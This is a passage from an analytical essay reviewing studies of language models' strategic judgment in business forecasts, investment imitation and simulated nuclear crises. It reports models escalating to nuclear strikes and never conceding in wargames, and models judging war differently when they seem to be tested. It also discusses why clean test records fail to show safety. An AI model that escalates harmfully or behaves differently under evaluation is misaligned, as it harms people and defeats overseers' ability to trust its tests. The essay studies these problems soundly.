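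Asking helps when someone answers. In *LHAW* (2026), researchers removed details from long tasks and let models question a user. On a set of software problems, GPT-5.2's success rate rose by 22 points to 91 percent, which fully made up for the missing details. Most models recovered only part of their lost performance. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that signals inside six smaller models could reveal when a question lacked information. But making the models ask whenever the signal fired didn't reliably improve their results, mainly because they used the answers poorly.

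A model copied from the dispatches alone would have an extreme form of that trouble. It could receive the scouts' report and be unable to use it, because it had no examples of the general responding to one. A language model can learn from manuals and other generals' letters that armies should avoid attacking a strong enemy. Its advantage over a pure copy is largest for facts like this, which someone else has explained.

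Developers can also train models to notice gaps. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used decisions that depend on two costs, such as whether to offer a student extra help. If unnecessary help costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, helping is worthwhile when the chance of dropping out is above

100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1 percent.

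The researchers then replaced one of the costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one saying that the help takes 45 minutes to arrange. After training on examples, small models learned to identify the missing cost and decline to decide. This training was a form of imitation, so copying can teach a model to recognize when it shouldn't act. But the models became worse at the complete problems, and the best results usually came from using one model to check for gaps and another to decide. It is also much easier to spot a missing number in a short paragraph than a scout nobody mentioned.

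### Learning once the fighting starts

A model that can't get the scouts' report might still learn from what happens. In the example, the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak before a blind attack. If the attack fails, the probability that he is strong rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89 percent.

After one defeat, the model has most of the information that scouts would have provided, and it can stop attacking if it still has an army. But a model that treats its own order to attack as evidence was already certain that the enemy was weak. It will attribute the defeat to the 10 percent of attacks that fail even against a weak enemy, and attack again.

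It is uncertain whether today's models reason in the first way or the second over a long series of events. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined three families of open models in games with hidden information. The models' internal estimates of the hidden facts were considerably more accurate than the estimates they reported when asked. But over long games, the internal estimates drifted from what the rules of probability require and gave too much weight to the earliest and latest evidence. The strongest commercial models may do better, and simulations in which models run a business for months test more of them over long series of events.

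Opponents can also supply false facts. *WARBENCH* (2026) scores military decisions from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 percent of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40 percent was contradictory. This suggests that asking more questions is a limited remedy when the enemy supplies some of the answers. The drop doesn't show that the model's judgment is worse than an officer's, because people would also do worse with bad information.

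Asking questions also takes time, which most of these tests ignore. Grant marched from Grand Gulf without waiting for an answer from Washington. A model that had learned always to ask before acting would have stayed there, waiting for a reply.

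## Tests of business judgment

Companies make high-stakes decisions far more often than armies do, and the results can usually be measured in dollars, so business is the easiest place to test strategic judgment. Researchers have compared language models with managers, investors and business students, and have trained simpler models to copy investors' choices.

### What a good score can't show

The language models in these tests had learned from ratings and rewards as well as by imitation, so their results don't directly show what imitation can do. A model that forecasts well may have learned its judgment from the text, or rewards for solving mathematics problems may have taught it to reason more carefully about what it already knew. If a model forecasts badly, the text may have lacked the necessary judgment, or post-training may have made the model too cautious to use what it had learned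 from the text.

To measure how much imitation contributes to a model's business judgment, researchers could make three copies of one pretrained model. They would leave one copy unchanged, train another only on example answers, and train the third with rewards. They would then test all three on the same decisions, using cases whose outcomes were not in the training data. The first two copies would have learned only by imitation, so if they did about as well as the rewarded copy, imitation would account for most of its performance. AlphaGo's developers ran a similar comparison in Go, where rewards helped a great deal. With language models, the unchanged copy may respond to a question with more questions, because it has only learned to continue text. Researchers could instead show it a few solved examples and then compare the probabilities it gives to each option.

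The test would also have to score results, because a well-written recommendation can be wrong. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) describes a 2023 field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group. On one business case, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet they finished faster and got higher marks for their write-ups. Agreement with experts is also weak evidence of good judgment. In another study the paper describes, GPT-3.5's ratings of startups correlated 0.52 with those of expert judges, but the model and the judges may have made the same mistakes.

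### Thirty Kickstarter projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided both problems by asking about results that nobody knew yet. Between October 31 and November 2, 2025, models and people predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to help bring proposed products to market. The projects were still collecting pledges, and all 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers posted the predictions online before the results came in.

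GPT-5 first wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out its name and the money raised so far. Each of 19 models then read the summaries two at a time, wrote a short analysis and picked a winner. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The score was the rank correlation between that ranking and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing gives about 0.

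The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, had each judge only three pairs, and pooled the answers into a single ranking. Three investors ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries while on camera and without internet access. They were MBA students or recent graduates who had worked in fields such as investment banking and venture capital.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 0.74, and most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19. Gemini put 79 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 67 percent for the best investor.

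Comparing the best of 19 models with the best of only three investors gives the models an advantage. But the 19 models averaged about 0.51, which is slightly better than the best investor. Thirty projects are a small sample, and if Gemini and the best investor were equally good, a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The gap between Gemini and the pooled managers was much too large to be explained by chance.

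The managers did far better on a measure that matters more to an investor. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, so most of an investor's return would depend on finding the few big winners. Csaszar and colleagues calculated what each ranking's top five projects raised as a percentage of what the true top five raised. The managers' top five reached 85 percent, about the same as the strongest models', while the best investor's reached only 50 percent. However, two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, account for 78 percent of the true top five's money, so a ranking's score depends mostly on whether it had both in its top five.

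Only the models took a second test, which used 26 other projects, and they scored somewhat lower on it. Their rankings in the two tests correlated at about 0.54, so a model's rank in the first is only a rough guide to how it would do in another.

Predicting how much a crowd will pledge lacks most of what makes a judgment strategic. No opponent responds to the prediction, the result is known within weeks, and the forecaster commits nothing. The task is more like making one of the estimates behind a decision, such as Grant's estimate of Pemberton's force. It may also suit imitation unusually well. People write constantly about what they like to buy, and a crowdfunding page shows both the pitch and the money raised, so the models may have learned from many complete cases, including failures. The record of corporate strategy seldom provides such cases.

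No text contained the answers, so the result still counts against the claim that models can only look backward, at least for this kind of forecast. Csaszar and colleagues accept that critics who make this claim have harder problems in mind, such as judging a new business model in an emerging industry.

Models that did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for experts, tended to forecast better, and differences in those scores accounted for 32 percent of the variation in forecasting performance. Scores on a test of broad academic knowledge accounted for only 4 percent. Developers often use rewards in post-training to improve the kind of reasoning the exam requires, so post-training may have helped. But the evidence is weak, because the 19 models differ in many other ways. Grok 4's reasoning version ranked the projects far better than its non-reasoning version, while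 DeepSeek's reasoning version did worse than its non-reasoning one. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, which were both in the tournament, are available in purely pretrained versions, so another team could rerun the test with those to see how much of the skill was there before post-training.

### Why combining forecasters hardly helped

In the Kickstarter test, groups of forecasters rarely beat their best member, even though averaging can cancel individual errors. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a score of 0.67, lower than Gemini's own 0.74. Combining the three best models gave about 0.69. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but the gain over Gemini alone was too small to distinguish from luck.

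A formula explains the first of these results. Suppose two forecasters' scores correlate r₁ and r₂ with the outcomes and c with each other. If we put their scores on the same scale and average them, the average correlates with the outcomes at

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + c)).

With scores of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.45 for the investor, the average beats Gemini alone only if c is below about 0.29. The combined score of 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58. Both values of c are approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations and the test used ranks. The investor was less accurate than Gemini and didn't disagree with it enough for averaging to help.

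Rankings from models in the same family are even more alike. Those from the GPT-5 models, except the smallest, had correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 with one another, so pooling them adds little independent information.

The comparison also set a high standard for the groups, because nobody knew in advance that Gemini would come first. Someone choosing a single model in October 2025 could reasonably have picked one of the Claude models, which did well on most other tests but ranked near the bottom here. Pooling protects against a choice like that. Goldberg's average of 29 psychologists' ratings beat the typical psychologist, which is easier than beating whoever turns out to be best.

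### Eight years at a battery company

Allen and McDonald's test is closer to strategy, because each decision limits the next. They used Back Bay Battery, a business school simulation in which the player runs a battery maker for eight years. About 80 percent of the company's sales come from an established type of battery, and the rest from a newer technology, supercapacitors. Every year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts into sales of the old battery. Supercapacitors need several years of research before many customers want them, but then their sales can grow very fast. A player who spends too much on them early runs out of cash, and one who badly misses the sales forecasts or loses money three years in a row gets fired.

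Allen and McDonald tested 34 models, 21 proprietary and 13 open. The models might have known the winning strategy from teaching materials, so the researchers rewrote the background briefing and used a program to change the names. Back Bay Battery became EnergyCo, for instance, and supercapacitors became Quantum Storage Cells. As a check, they asked six models how to win at Back Bay Battery, and four described it in detail. None of the six gave useful advice when asked about the EnergyCo simulation.

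That check shows that the new name alone doesn't prompt a model to recall what it learned about the game. A model might still recognize the game from its structure after reading the whole briefing, with its two technologies, three customer groups and eight years of figures.

The score is the average of total profit, total revenue, and sales of the new technology in the final year, each scaled so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. For comparison, Allen and McDonald used the first attempts of 249 MBA students from five classes between 2018 and 2025. The comparison is rough, since the students played at home, some may have used AI, and their course covered just this kind of problem.

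In the main runs, from August 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the students' average, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had scored far below it. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored below the students' average, although they were stronger on most other tests. Most of the open models did worse than the proprietary ones. The researchers ran four newer models in December 2025 and report that two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, also scored below the students.

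The weaker group made good profits from the old battery and spent very little on the new one. In one run, GPT-5 decided to "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" (QSC is the disguised supercapacitor). These models also got fired earlier, but GPT-5 and o3 still earned high profits and sold little of the new technology in an easier version of the game without firing.

Nobody told the models what to aim for, so a model that pursued profit wasn't violating its instructions. The ranking depends partly on how much each result counts. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for the new technology, while another scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The second wins by 0.57 to 0.43 if all three count equally. If profit counts for two-thirds and the other results for a sixth each, the first wins by 0.67 to 0.58. Still, a company with a declining product and nothing to replace it is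 in trouble after the eighth year, which its profits up to then don't reflect.

Allen and McDonald also tried specifically telling the models to focus on the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the best models had done with a vaguer instruction. Models such as o3-mini did much worse than before, because they overspent on the new technology and were fired.

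The researchers suggest that developers have tuned the newest models for coding, science and chat at the expense of this kind of judgment. If so, post-training damaged an ability that models had gained in pretraining. Their own results complicate this explanation. The versions of o3 and o4-mini they tested were both released on April 16, 2025, yet of the two, only o4-mini beat the students. Claude Sonnet 4 came out a month later and was among the best. OpenAI also trained o3-mini and o4-mini to reason using rewards, so reward training in general can't be the cause. The smaller, cheaper models mostly did better, and nobody has explained why.

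A high score is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because the simulation's rules are based on one theory of business. Clayton Christensen, who designed the simulation with Willy Shih, was famous for arguing that established companies fail by neglecting new technologies that look unpromising at first. A model can do well by applying that lesson, which business writers have repeated for decades. Doing so unprompted in a disguised case is an achievement, since GPT-5 had almost certainly learned the theory from text too and still acted against it. But a high score doesn't show that the lesson is right for any actual company.

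These scores are about a year old or older. The benchmark's own page, *BBB Benchmark*, describes a recent decline among the latest models. Allen and McDonald recommend testing how different kinds of training affect the results, for instance by training a model on strategy cases and their teaching notes, which would test imitation directly.

### Copying fund managers

Investment offers cleaner evidence about imitation, because researchers can train a model solely to predict what investors did. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) did this with data on 1,706 American stock funds from 1990 to 2023. They used small neural networks, not language models, and didn't reward them for profitable trades. For each stock in a fund, a network predicted whether the manager would buy more in the next quarter, sell some, or keep the holding within 1 percent of its size. It could use the fund's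 past holdings, facts about the stock, the trades of similar funds and the state of the economy. The researchers trained each network on 20 quarters of data and tested it on the next eight.

The networks predicted the managers' actions correctly 71 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the manager's most common action. Managers were easier to predict if they had been in the job longer or ran several funds at once, and harder to predict if they had more of their own money in the fund.

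The managers who were easiest to copy performed worse. Over the following year, the most predictable fifth of managers earned 0.42 percent less than similar funds, while the least predictable fifth earned 0.36 percent more. The gap remained after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for known kinds of investment risk, and predictability was still linked to performance after they adjusted for how far each fund's holdings differed from its benchmark index.

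This result differs from Goldberg's finding that formulas modeling psychologists' judgments slightly outperformed the psychologists by leaving out their inconsistency. The least predictable fund managers did best, whereas we would expect them to do worst if managers departed from their usual patterns mainly through carelessness. This suggests that many of their departures were responses to information the network didn't have. That supports the skeptics of imitation, although a gap of about 0.8 percent a year is modest.

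Within each fund, the stocks whose trades the network predicted wrongly also did better, returning 7.98 percent a year compared with 7.07 percent for the others. This is weaker evidence of skill than it appears, because a stock that rose after a manager unexpectedly sold it counts toward the higher figure even though selling it was a mistake.

At a conference in December 2025, the economist Jonathan Reuter questioned how much the networks had copied. In Reuter (2025), *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, he argues that predicting whether a manager will buy or sell is only a first step toward predicting how much the manager will trade, and when. He joked that he could predict Lauren Cohen's presentation style and success at publishing without being able to replicate either. Reuter also isn't convinced that unpredictable trades reflect skill. For example, even a skilled manager may have to trade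 in predictable ways that lower returns when the fund's investors keep adding and withdrawing money.

The reported returns show which managers did well and which were easy to predict, but not how much money the network would have made, because none of the returns come from a fund it ran.

### Copying investors or learning from their results

Venture capitalists face choices more like a strategist's, because they have little information, can't easily get their money back, and wait years for a result. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used the same data to train one model to predict which young companies these investors would back and another to predict which would succeed. This comes close to the comparison needed for language models.

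The data covered 121,936 French companies that started between 1998 and 2010, including those that never received venture capital. The models were trained on three groups of companies and tested on a fourth, later group. Given one company that investors had backed and one they hadn't, the imitating model picked the backed one 77 percent of the time. Even with only the founder's sex, age and education as inputs, it was right about 60 percent of the time.

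A model that copied these investors would have had real skill, because the typical company they backed ranked above 83 percent of all companies in its predicted chance of a successful exit, such as a sale or a stock-market listing. But it would also have learned their prejudices. The investors favored founders who were men, lived in Paris or had attended elite schools by more than those founders' higher success rates justified. Lyonnet and Stern estimate the excess at about 1.4 times for men, twice for Parisians and three times for graduates of elite schools. Training a model to copy the investors would reward it for repeating this mistake, while the model trained on companies' success got no such reward.

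The investors also passed over companies that the success model rated highly and that later did well. Even among companies in the industries and places that venture capitalists like, choosing those the model rated highest would have raised the investors' average return multiple by about 50 percent. That figure is an estimate, because a company without venture funding has no venture return to measure. Some of the founders may not have wanted the money, and the investors may have known things that weren't in the data.

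Learning from results also has a weakness. Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* (2023, revised 2025) found that real investors who adopted such tools backed fewer of the rare, enormous successes, as Felin noted. These investors also got better at avoiding failures, but only among startups that resembled earlier ones.

In HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli explains that he measured this by comparing each startup's business description with those of earlier venture-funded startups in the same industry. Investment firms that adopt AI might already differ from other firms, so he also used the arrival of Amazon's cloud computing service, which made software companies cheaper to start. This left some investors with many more startups to assess and a stronger reason to automate. The results were consistent with the tools themselves changing what investors chose. The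 tools find patterns in the records of past startups, and those records contain little information about a company unlike any of them.

Lyonnet and Stern's success model predicted well among the best performers, so training on results doesn't always miss them. Part of the difference from Bonelli's findings may come from how success was measured. Lyonnet and Stern mainly used revenue, and a company can earn a lot with a familiar product, while Bonelli looked for stock-market listings and highly cited patents. Lyonnet and Stern's model was also trained on thousands of companies that investors had ignored, which a venture firm's own records would mostly leave out.

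Venture capitalists have traditionally found companies through professional contacts, but the tools may also lead them to companies they would otherwise never have heard about. Crumling (2024), in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, argues that promising companies become easier to find because the tools can identify any startup with a digital presence. This is compatible with Bonelli's result, because a firm can search more widely and still prefer companies whose business looks familiar.

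## Tests of military and diplomatic judgment

Governments learn much less about the wars they avoided than investors can eventually learn about the companies they turned down, and no crisis between nuclear powers has ever ended in nuclear war. Researchers who test language models on military and diplomatic decisions therefore have to score something other than real results, and they have mostly used examiners' grades, victory in a simulated war, or agreement with human experts.

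### The War College's oral examination

The US Army War College, which educates senior officers, examines its students orally after their core courses. Faculty choose three questions from a list of 12 that students have seen. The student answers each for about five minutes, and the examiners then ask whatever they like for another ten. Three faculty panels gave a version of this examination to four commercial models in February and March 2026, as part of the MilBench pilot project (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026, *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*). The models answered aloud and had no course materials. The examiners graded how well they combined ideas from different courses, how they thought about strategy, and how they communicated.

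All four models passed. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.33, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.2 both averaged 3.38, and Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.28. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance average or better compared with graduating students.

The models' ranking is less certain than the finding that they passed. All the examiners knew they were grading AI. Claude spoke to one panel for nine or ten minutes at a time, while the other models typically stopped within a minute, which gave the examiners less to grade. Claude's lead was statistically significant, but its 16 grades came from only three panels, and the three grades for a single performance are hardly independent. One examiner gave grades averaging an A but later predicted in a survey that the models would do poorly or fail.

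Boyce and colleagues deny that passing the examination shows military judgment. They say it tests whether someone has grasped strategic frameworks, while judgment means making independent decisions when the consequences are serious. They also noticed that the models gave way when challenged instead of defending a position. One of their examples is weak, because Claude conceded at once when an examiner pointed out a planning error, as a good officer should. Examiners would learn more by challenging sound answers as often as mistaken ones. If a model backs down 90 percent of the time in both cases, an examiner can't infer from its concession that the answer was wrong.

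*MA-Bench* (2026) grades written plans for invented military operations. The model reads a packet of documents and writes a brief, which graders check against a list that experts have validated. One list has 170 items. Because the operations are invented, the model can't have learned the answers in training. Graders can use the list to catch a plan that omits fuel, but not to tell whether the enemy would have behaved as the plan assumed.

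### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Other researchers have models make choices and then face an opponent's response. The best-known experiment is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

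On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It picked from 30 descriptions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Both sides chose at the same time. Nuclear-level actions carried a small risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

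In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller weapons. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened the enemy's cities. The 95 percent figure appears to count anything at or above the tactical level, including threats against cities and the results of accidents, so deliberate strikes may have been somewhat less common. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

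Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

GPT-5.2 behaved differently when the game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models and reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight and reached that level every time. Payne suggests that human ratings in post-training taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, though he can't check this without access to its training. He also concedes that the games with deadlines had different stories from those without. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another, it was plotting to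 overthrow the government.

### What the game rewarded

The rules gave the models good reasons to escalate. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost ground unless its rival conceded at least as much. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score didn't include civilian deaths.

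In this game, one side's gain was always the other's loss, so no bargain could leave both better off. A deal like the secret trade that helped end the Cuban missile crisis would have made little sense.

Some of the instructions also discouraged retreat. In one scenario, allies had warned that they would reconsider their commitments if the leader backed down. In another, hesitation meant annihilation, and success required "decisive nuclear action." A model that simply took its briefing as true would have escalated. A related worry is that the Cold War setting steered the models. Payne replies that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. This shows that the setting didn't determine everything they did, but it doesn't explain why none of them ever made a concession.

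A simple calculation separates good play from good judgment. Suppose a side that is losing on the last turn can accept defeat or escalate. If it escalates, it wins with probability p and otherwise causes a nuclear war. If defeat costs 1 and nuclear war costs W, escalation is the better choice only when

(1 − p)W < 1.

If a game treats nuclear war the same as any other defeat (W = 1), any chance of winning is enough to justify the risk. If nuclear war is 100 times as bad as defeat (W = 100), the leader needs to be more than 99 percent sure of winning. GPT-5.2's late nuclear attacks may therefore have been skillful play but terrible judgment, and we can't tell from its six wins in eight games whether its judgment was good.

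### Blaming the books or the objective

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the writing that models learn from. Classic writers on nuclear strategy, such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, analyzed threats and resolve. Far fewer people have written about how to stop a nuclear war after the first strikes, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war.

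Governments add to the imbalance by exaggerating in official statements how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if rivals believe the threat. Officials discuss the limits of those threats in private, and Panda and Reddie think such discussions seldom reach the training data. A model that learned accurately from everything governments publish could still overestimate their readiness to fight a nuclear war.

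This is plausible, and it fits what historians found when they compared accounts of the missile crisis with the recordings. But Panda and Reddie didn't measure how much of the training text is coercive. That text must also include many histories that praise Kennedy and Khrushchev for pulling back, and decades of writing against nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 and Claude presumably learned from much of the same text, yet without a deadline GPT-5.2 was restrained and Claude was aggressive. Panda and Reddie also wrongly present Payne's hypothesis about human ratings as an explanation of why models escalate, when he proposed it to explain why GPT-5.2 held back.

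League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the way the game is set up. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis. The game turned nuclear when League and Dawson finally told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

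League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say this can't settle the question. Suppose they ran each version three times and saw nuclear use in all three games with the objective and in none without it. If the objective made no difference, that pattern would still arise by chance one time in 20. A version that leads to nuclear use 60 percent of the time would produce three games in a row without it about 6 percent of the time. League and Dawson also kept changing the game until they saw escalation, which gave them more opportunities to see it by chance.

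More runs of the same three games wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because both predict the result. Perhaps any competent player would use nuclear weapons if told to win a dispute that it couldn't win otherwise. Or perhaps the order to win prompts a model to imitate Schelling and Kahn, since they wrote about countries trying to get their way. Comparing these games with Payne's wouldn't settle the question, because his differed in at least two ways. His players had set objectives and chose from a menu.

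### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers would have to vary a model's training text to test the effect of the writing. They could make three copies of one pretrained model, train two of them further on different kinds of text, and give all three the same post-training. The two sets of extra text should match in length, period and quality, and neither should describe the game. Each copy would then play every version of the same crisis.

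| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Extra training text | None; writing about threats and resolve; writing about settlements and retreats |
| Red's objective | None; settle the dispute on its own terms; settle it with the fewest deaths |
| Moves | Chosen from a menu; described in the player's own words |
| Rules | The more aggressive side gains; both sides can gain from a settlement |

If Panda and Reddie are right, the copy trained on threats should escalate more than the copy trained on settlements, even with the same objective and rules. If League and Dawson's alternative is right, telling Red to win should increase escalation by about the same amount in all three copies. If both are partly right, the objective should have its largest effect on the copy trained on threats. And if the models offered concessions once a settlement could benefit both sides, Payne's rules would seem to explain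 the absence of concessions in his games.

The table gives 36 combinations. With 100 games of each, researchers could usually detect a difference of about 20 percentage points between any two, and comparisons that pool many combinations would be more precise. The total of 3,600 games is feasible. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a crisis over Greenland, has an archive of 3,615 game files, although its main analysis uses only the games in English.

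The opponent also needs to stay the same, since one aggressive early move can change everything that follows. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) handles this by writing the first nine rounds of a crisis in advance and letting the model decide only the tenth. The study varies only the language, so any difference in the decisions must come from that. A fixed history can't show how a model would have avoided the crisis, so some games would need a scripted opponent that responds to the model's moves.

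### Models and experts in the same game

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), put national security experts and language models through the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by how the scenario was presented. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of how the concern began than of what current models would do.

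A model that differs from the experts isn't necessarily wrong. None of the experts had fought a nuclear war either, and nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers opposed the trade he made. The rules of a game can also change how people play. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites research by Emery, who found that computer-assisted wargames could produce more rational play but also more nuclear use. Experts should therefore play several versions in the table. If they escalated as much as the models when told to win, the objective would explain the escalation better than anything peculiar to the models' training.

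Agreement with people is the right standard when a model plays the enemy in an exercise. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) examines whether AI can behave as realistically and coherently as a state would in an Arctic crisis. A model in that role should make the mistakes the real leader would make, which is what imitation trains it to do.

Margo Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models can replace human players in wargames because, she argues, people hold grudges, forget things, and care above all about survival. She may be right that a model without these traits is a poor substitute for a person, but it could still give good advice without grudges or a bad memory, since neither improves a decision. Her point about survival is more serious, because a player that doesn't put survival first may accept risks that no sensible leader would.

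Military simulations with a clear winner avoid some of these difficulties. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an agent built on a language model won an average of about 40 percent of its games across 13 scenarios against the game platform's demonstration opponents. In one scenario it won every game against one side and none against the other, so a win rate can depend heavily on which side a player gets.

The US Marine Corps has organized a larger contest between people and AI, the Mindgame tournament, which involves simulated drone swarms and carrier groups. It was due to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027, so it has no results yet. According to Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, the AI opponent relies on computational game theory, and a language model only helps the human players review their games. The results will therefore provide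 little evidence about imitation.

### Why a clean record doesn't show that a model is safe

A benchmark usually measures how often a model gets the right answer, which is a poor guide when a single wrong answer could be catastrophic. Suppose a model would launch a nuclear attack without good reason in one crisis out of 1,000. It would have about a 90 percent chance of completing a test of 100 crises without such a launch. To be 95 percent confident that a model's launch rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 crises without one.

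Even then, they would have shown only that the model was safe in crises like the ones they tested. Anyone who had seen only GPT-5.2's games without a deadline would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. This problem is worse in open-ended wargames, the subject of *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), because players can make moves that the designers never thought to test.

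A model may also answer differently because it is being tested. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine made a choice when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. An officer's real request for advice might resemble neither prompt, so the refusals may not show that a model is safe, nor the moves that it is dangerous. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem.

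### Judging a decision without knowing its result

History is very little help in judging what makes a good choice in a nuclear crisis. Suppose there have been ten crises as dangerous as the one in 1962, each with a 26 percent chance of nuclear war. The world would still have had about a 5 percent chance of getting through all ten, so the peaceful outcomes can't show that the leaders' decisions were safe. Payne similarly raises the possibility that the taboo against nuclear weapons looks strong only because we have never seen it under enough pressure.

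Winning a simulated crisis is not an adequate test of judgment, because the winning move can be one that almost everyone would condemn. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. If that country launches them, it destroys its rival, faces no retaliation and wins the game.

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) lists 413 papers that combine a relevant subject with a relevant method, but warns against treating them all as direct evidence about statecraft.

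Researchers can still identify some bad judgment without knowing what the right decision was. If a model recommends a launch in English and restraint in Japanese, given the same facts and history, something irrelevant has changed its advice. Consistency is therefore a useful test for errors, but passing it proves little, because a model could give the same bad advice in every language.

They can also score the forecasts behind a decision. In Payne's tournament, the models predicted each other's next actions on a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's predictions were wrong by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But these averages give equally large errors the same weight, however much is at stake. In one game, Claude was close to winning with two turns left when it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign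 of weakness and expected a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won the game.
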